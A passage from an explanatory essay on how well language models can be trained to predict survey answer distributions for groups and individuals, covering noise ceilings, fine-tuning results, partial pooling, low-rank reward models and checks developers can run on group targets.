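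$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p\,(y_i \mid x_{1:n},\, y_{1:m})\right]$$

The network predicts the remaining shares from the first *m*. After training on many groups, it can make predictions for a new group from 15 or 20 examples without further training. On groups not used in training, it scored 7.1% higher than the next-best method for American demographic groups and 8.4% higher for countries.

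The sum treats the hidden shares as independent of each other, given the examples. Zhao and colleagues also tried modelling the connections between the shares but found no noticeable improvement. Those connections are between a group's percentages, though, and the data do not record which opinions individual members combine.

The method requires that groups with similar percentages on some questions also have similar percentages on others. This can be true even if opinions are barely correlated within each group, so weak constraint doesn't necessarily prevent the method from working.

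Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to individuals, using 100 people from each of 15 surveys. The network used 12 of a person's answers to predict 18 others on the same topic, and it was more accurate than the alternatives. Predictions for individuals can't rely on averages, so their accuracy depends on how closely connected a person's opinions are. Opinions on one topic, such as guns, are usually more closely connected than opinions on different topics.

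### How well can anyone predict a single answer?

Suppose half of the variation in answers to a question is noise, as Achen's analysis suggested for a typical policy question. The reliability is then 0.5. Even someone who knew each person's true opinion could not predict their answers with a correlation above √0.5, or about 0.71. This limit is called the *noise ceiling*, and training cannot raise it.

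The table compares this ceiling with more realistic predictors. It assumes that opinions do not change between interviews and that a tenth of the variation in answers lies between groups, which is near the top of the range for countries.

| What we know about the person | Correlation with their answer | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Their answer to a question on another subject | 0.20 | 4% |
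| The exact average of their group | 0.32 | 10% |
| Their own earlier answer to the same question | 0.50 | 25% |
| Their true opinion | 0.71 | 50% |

A correlation of 0.20 reduces the typical error in guessing someone's answer by only 2%. Asking the person once, even with a noisy question, is more informative than knowing their country's average exactly.

Adding answers on more subjects helps less than one might hope. If *k* known answers all correlate at *r* with the answer we want to predict, and also with each other, the best combination of them explains a share

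$$R^2 = \frac{k r^2}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

of its variation. At the average correlation of 0.15 found in Belgium and the United States, one answer explains 2%, ten explain 10%, and fifty explain 13%. Even an unlimited number could not explain more than 15%, because all they reveal is the person's position on one weak common dimension. Lauderdale and colleagues' estimate for such a dimension was 14%.

### Which uses survive

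If a developer has surveyed a group on a question and wants the model to report how its members answered, weak constraint isn't a problem. Predicting their answers to questions the survey didn't ask is harder. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) distinguishes between improving an estimate based on a few answers to a question and estimating the answers to a question that has none. In a test by Cao and colleagues, having data on the question helped more than having data on the country. They scored predictions from 0 to 1 by their similarity to the real distribution. One trained model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, scored 0.88 on questions from its training when it predicted answers for African countries that were not in the training, but 0.78 on new questions about countries that were.

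If a model's output presents the majority opinion on each issue as the group's view, few members may hold all of those opinions. The output would be more accurate if it showed that most members take one view and many take another.

The least secure use is inferring what a particular member thinks. *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained three small models on a large collection of interviews and survey answers, then tested whether they could predict from a description of a person whether that person's attitude to a topic was positive, neutral or negative. They were right 55 to 57% of the time, compared with 45% for the best model without this training and 33% expected from random guessing, but they were still wrong for more than two people in five.

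Training raised the accuracy of one of the three models, Mistral, from 40% with a few examples in the prompt to 57%. The error in its predictions of groups' overall attitudes hardly changed, falling from 0.302 to 0.297. A model can therefore predict a group's percentages equally well whether or not it is good at telling which members hold which view.

### The evidence that group training helps

Lin and Wei report the most direct evidence for community-level alignment. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the community preferences collected for CommunityBench, then tested it on SocioBench, which measures how well models simulate individuals' answers to sociological surveys. Training on these preferences gave consistently higher accuracy than describing a person's demographics in the prompt.

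Lin and Wei also tried showing a model earlier statements by social media users with the same demographic characteristics as the person. Training the model worked better in most subject areas, but showing it statements worked better on social inequality, and combining the two methods was not reliably better than using one. The most useful characteristic depended on the subject. For example, religion mattered most for questions about citizenship, and social status mattered most for questions about the role of government. A profile combining all the characteristics was the most accurate.

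Training on surveys also improves predictions for new questions. Suh and colleagues tested their models on polls about topics that were not in the training data. They measured error by how much of the predicted distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the real one. For the largest model, Llama-3-70B, the error fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 after training. For the smaller models, it fell by 37 to 40%. Two random samples of the same people differed by 0.031, so the largest model's remaining error was about three times what sampling alone would produce.

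More data should reduce this error, but slowly. A quarter of the training data produced about three quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would lower the error for one model, Mistral-7B, from 0.096 to about 0.07.

### Do these gains need coherent groups?

Group averages that help predict members' answers could produce all of these results. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equal-sized group support a policy. Guessing that each person agrees with their group's majority is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% when ignoring the groups. This works even if, within each group, members disagree on every issue and their opinions on different issues are unrelated.

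The same applies to combining several identities, as Lin and Wei did. If religion, social status, age and region each explain an independent 3% of the variation in an answer, together they explain 12%, which gives a correlation of 0.35. The combined profile would be the most accurate, even though none of the four groups would be close to coherent.

Some of the gain may not depend on groups. Cao and colleagues tested this by replacing the country in the question given to the model with a random one. The table shows their results, averaged over seven models, for new questions about countries included in the training.

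| Prediction | Similarity to the real distribution |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.67 |
| After training, with a random country named | 0.76 |
| After training, with the right country named | 0.78 |

About 83% of the improvement remained when the models answered for the wrong country, though the share ranged from 33% to 95% across models. Much of what the models learned must therefore have been what survey answers look like in general, such as how widely people spread across the options. Part of this result is unsurprising, because a random country's distribution of answers is often close to the right one. But Cao and colleagues found that the models' predictions varied less between countries than people's real answers do.

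Suh and colleagues found clearer signs that their models had learned about particular groups. Before training, changing the education level named in the prompt made little systematic difference to how well Llama-2-7B's predictions fitted a group. After training that included only two of the six levels, its predictions fitted best when the prompt named the right level or one close to it, as in the human data. The model also improved nearly as much for age groups, which were not in the training, as for the groups that were.

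The survey data used for training didn't include the age groups, so the model can't have learned their opinions from it. Some of the improvement was probably general, and some may have come from information the model had already acquired from text. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, by Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, supports the second explanation. They found that estimates of groups' opinions based on a model's internal activity matched the human distributions 52 to 66% better than the model's answers did. This improvement was competitive with fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may partly help models express differences between groups that they already encode.

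The SocioBench result leaves the same question open, which researchers could answer by training a second model on the same Reddit votes with the community names shuffled. The gain would have come from general information about people's preferences if that model did equally well, and at least partly from differences between communities if it did worse. Neither outcome would show that the members of a community agree with each other, which Lin and Wei's argument for community-level alignment assumes.

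### Other targets

Keeping the whole distribution of answers is the easiest improvement on a single group answer, but a model can fit the overall distribution well and still make large errors about subgroups. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equally large subgroups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose a given answer. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall 50% right. Their solution is to check the subgroups as well as the total.

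Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to represent disagreement within subgroups without training on survey answers. For each question, their method has four steps:

1. It divides a country's population by age, gender and other characteristics relevant to the question.
2. A language model writes several different perspectives for each subgroup.
3. A model predicts a distribution of answers from each perspective.
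4. The method averages the distributions within each subgroup and then across subgroups.

Across four models and two sets of questions, Wu and colleagues' method reduced the error by 8.4 to 26.4% compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that uses one specialized model per community. Wu and colleagues also tested both their method and Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning on questions that the fine-tuning had not covered. Fine-tuning had a lower error for Mistral-7B (0.217 against 0.292) but a higher error for the other three models (0.314 to 0.539). The new method's errors ranged from 0.270 to 0.292 across all four models.

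An error of 0.27 is still considerable. A model would get it by predicting an even split when the real one is at least as lopsided as 80 to 20. The invented perspectives also may not resemble real subgroups. If the predictions for each subgroup were accurate, weighting subgroups by size should work best, but weighting them equally worked slightly better. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for larger subgroups, which helps explain this. The method may succeed mainly because averaging many perspectives makes a model's predictions less one-sided.

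When subgroups are small, *partial pooling* reduces the noise by moving each subgroup's average towards the overall one. With *n* respondents in a subgroup, the weight on its own average is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/n}$$

where *σ*²_B is the true variance between subgroups and *σ*²_W is the variance within them. Take the earlier example of 50 subgroups with 20 people each, where 2% of the variation lies between subgroups. The weight is 0.29, so if 70% of a subgroup and 50% of the whole sample support a policy, the pooled estimate for the subgroup is 56%.

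If we estimated each subgroup's average from its own raw average, the typical error would be 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 using the overall average and 0.12 using partial pooling. Using the raw averages would therefore be worse than ignoring the subgroups. But partial pooling assumes that the subgroups vary around a common average, so it can erase a real difference if a small subgroup is exceptional.

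Developers can also let the data determine the subgroups. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method called low-rank reward modelling, which learns a small number of reward functions *V* and gives each annotator *n* their own mixture of them:

$$R_n = \sum_k w_{nk} V_k$$

In the example about duty to parents, two reward functions would be enough to remove the false prediction that most people prefer balance to duty, because the 55 members and the 45 members would each get a ranking that fits them.

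A few reward functions may capture preferences between chatbot replies better than a few dimensions capture political opinions, since many people choose replies for their helpfulness rather than the values they express. But the functions need not correspond to real communities. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing whether the same functions emerge from different samples of the data, whether they predict answers to new questions, and whether they add anything to simple descriptions of people. Each new user must also compare some replies before the method can choose a mixture of functions for them.

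At that point the target is close to an individual value profile. This avoids averaging over people who disagree, and a developer can make the profile more reliable by asking about each topic several times. But weak constraint still limits what the developer can infer from it about the person's views on other topics.

Group averages are most useful when a person hasn't answered yet. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, a person's own previous answer explains 25% of the variation in their next one, and adding their group's average raises this only to 28%. A developer could therefore start with the group's distribution and give it less weight as the person reveals their own views.

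### Checks before training on a group

A developer can find out fairly cheaply whether a group target suits the intended use. The developer can first ask some members the same questions again after a few weeks, when few will have really changed their minds. With 200 people, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers has a margin of error of about 0.1. If the correlation is only 0.3, even a perfect model could not exceed a correlation of 0.55 with individual answers. Rewording some questions would also show whether the group's percentages depend on the wording.

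The developer can next calculate how much of the total variation lies between groups rather than within them, then shuffle people at random into groups of the same sizes and repeat the calculation. If the real groups differ no more than the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that separate targets would help. After training, the developer can swap the groups' names in the prompts, as Cao and colleagues did, to see whether the model's predictions depend on being given the right group.

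If the model will play individual members or answer questions the survey did not cover, the developer also needs the joint distribution of answers, which means keeping each respondent's answers together, not just the percentages. The correlations between simulated members' answers should differ from those in the real sample by little more than the correlations in two random halves of that sample differ from each other. It also helps to count how many members hold most of the majority opinions. If few do, the model should describe the group's views without speaking as a typical member.

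Finally, the developer should check whether the target is out of date. Suh and colleagues did not test how well their models follow changes in opinion. A developer who has two survey waves can train on the first, predict the second, and check whether the predictions are more accurate than simply reusing the first wave's percentages. Before each new round of training, the developer should re-ask the questions whose percentages changed a lot between waves.
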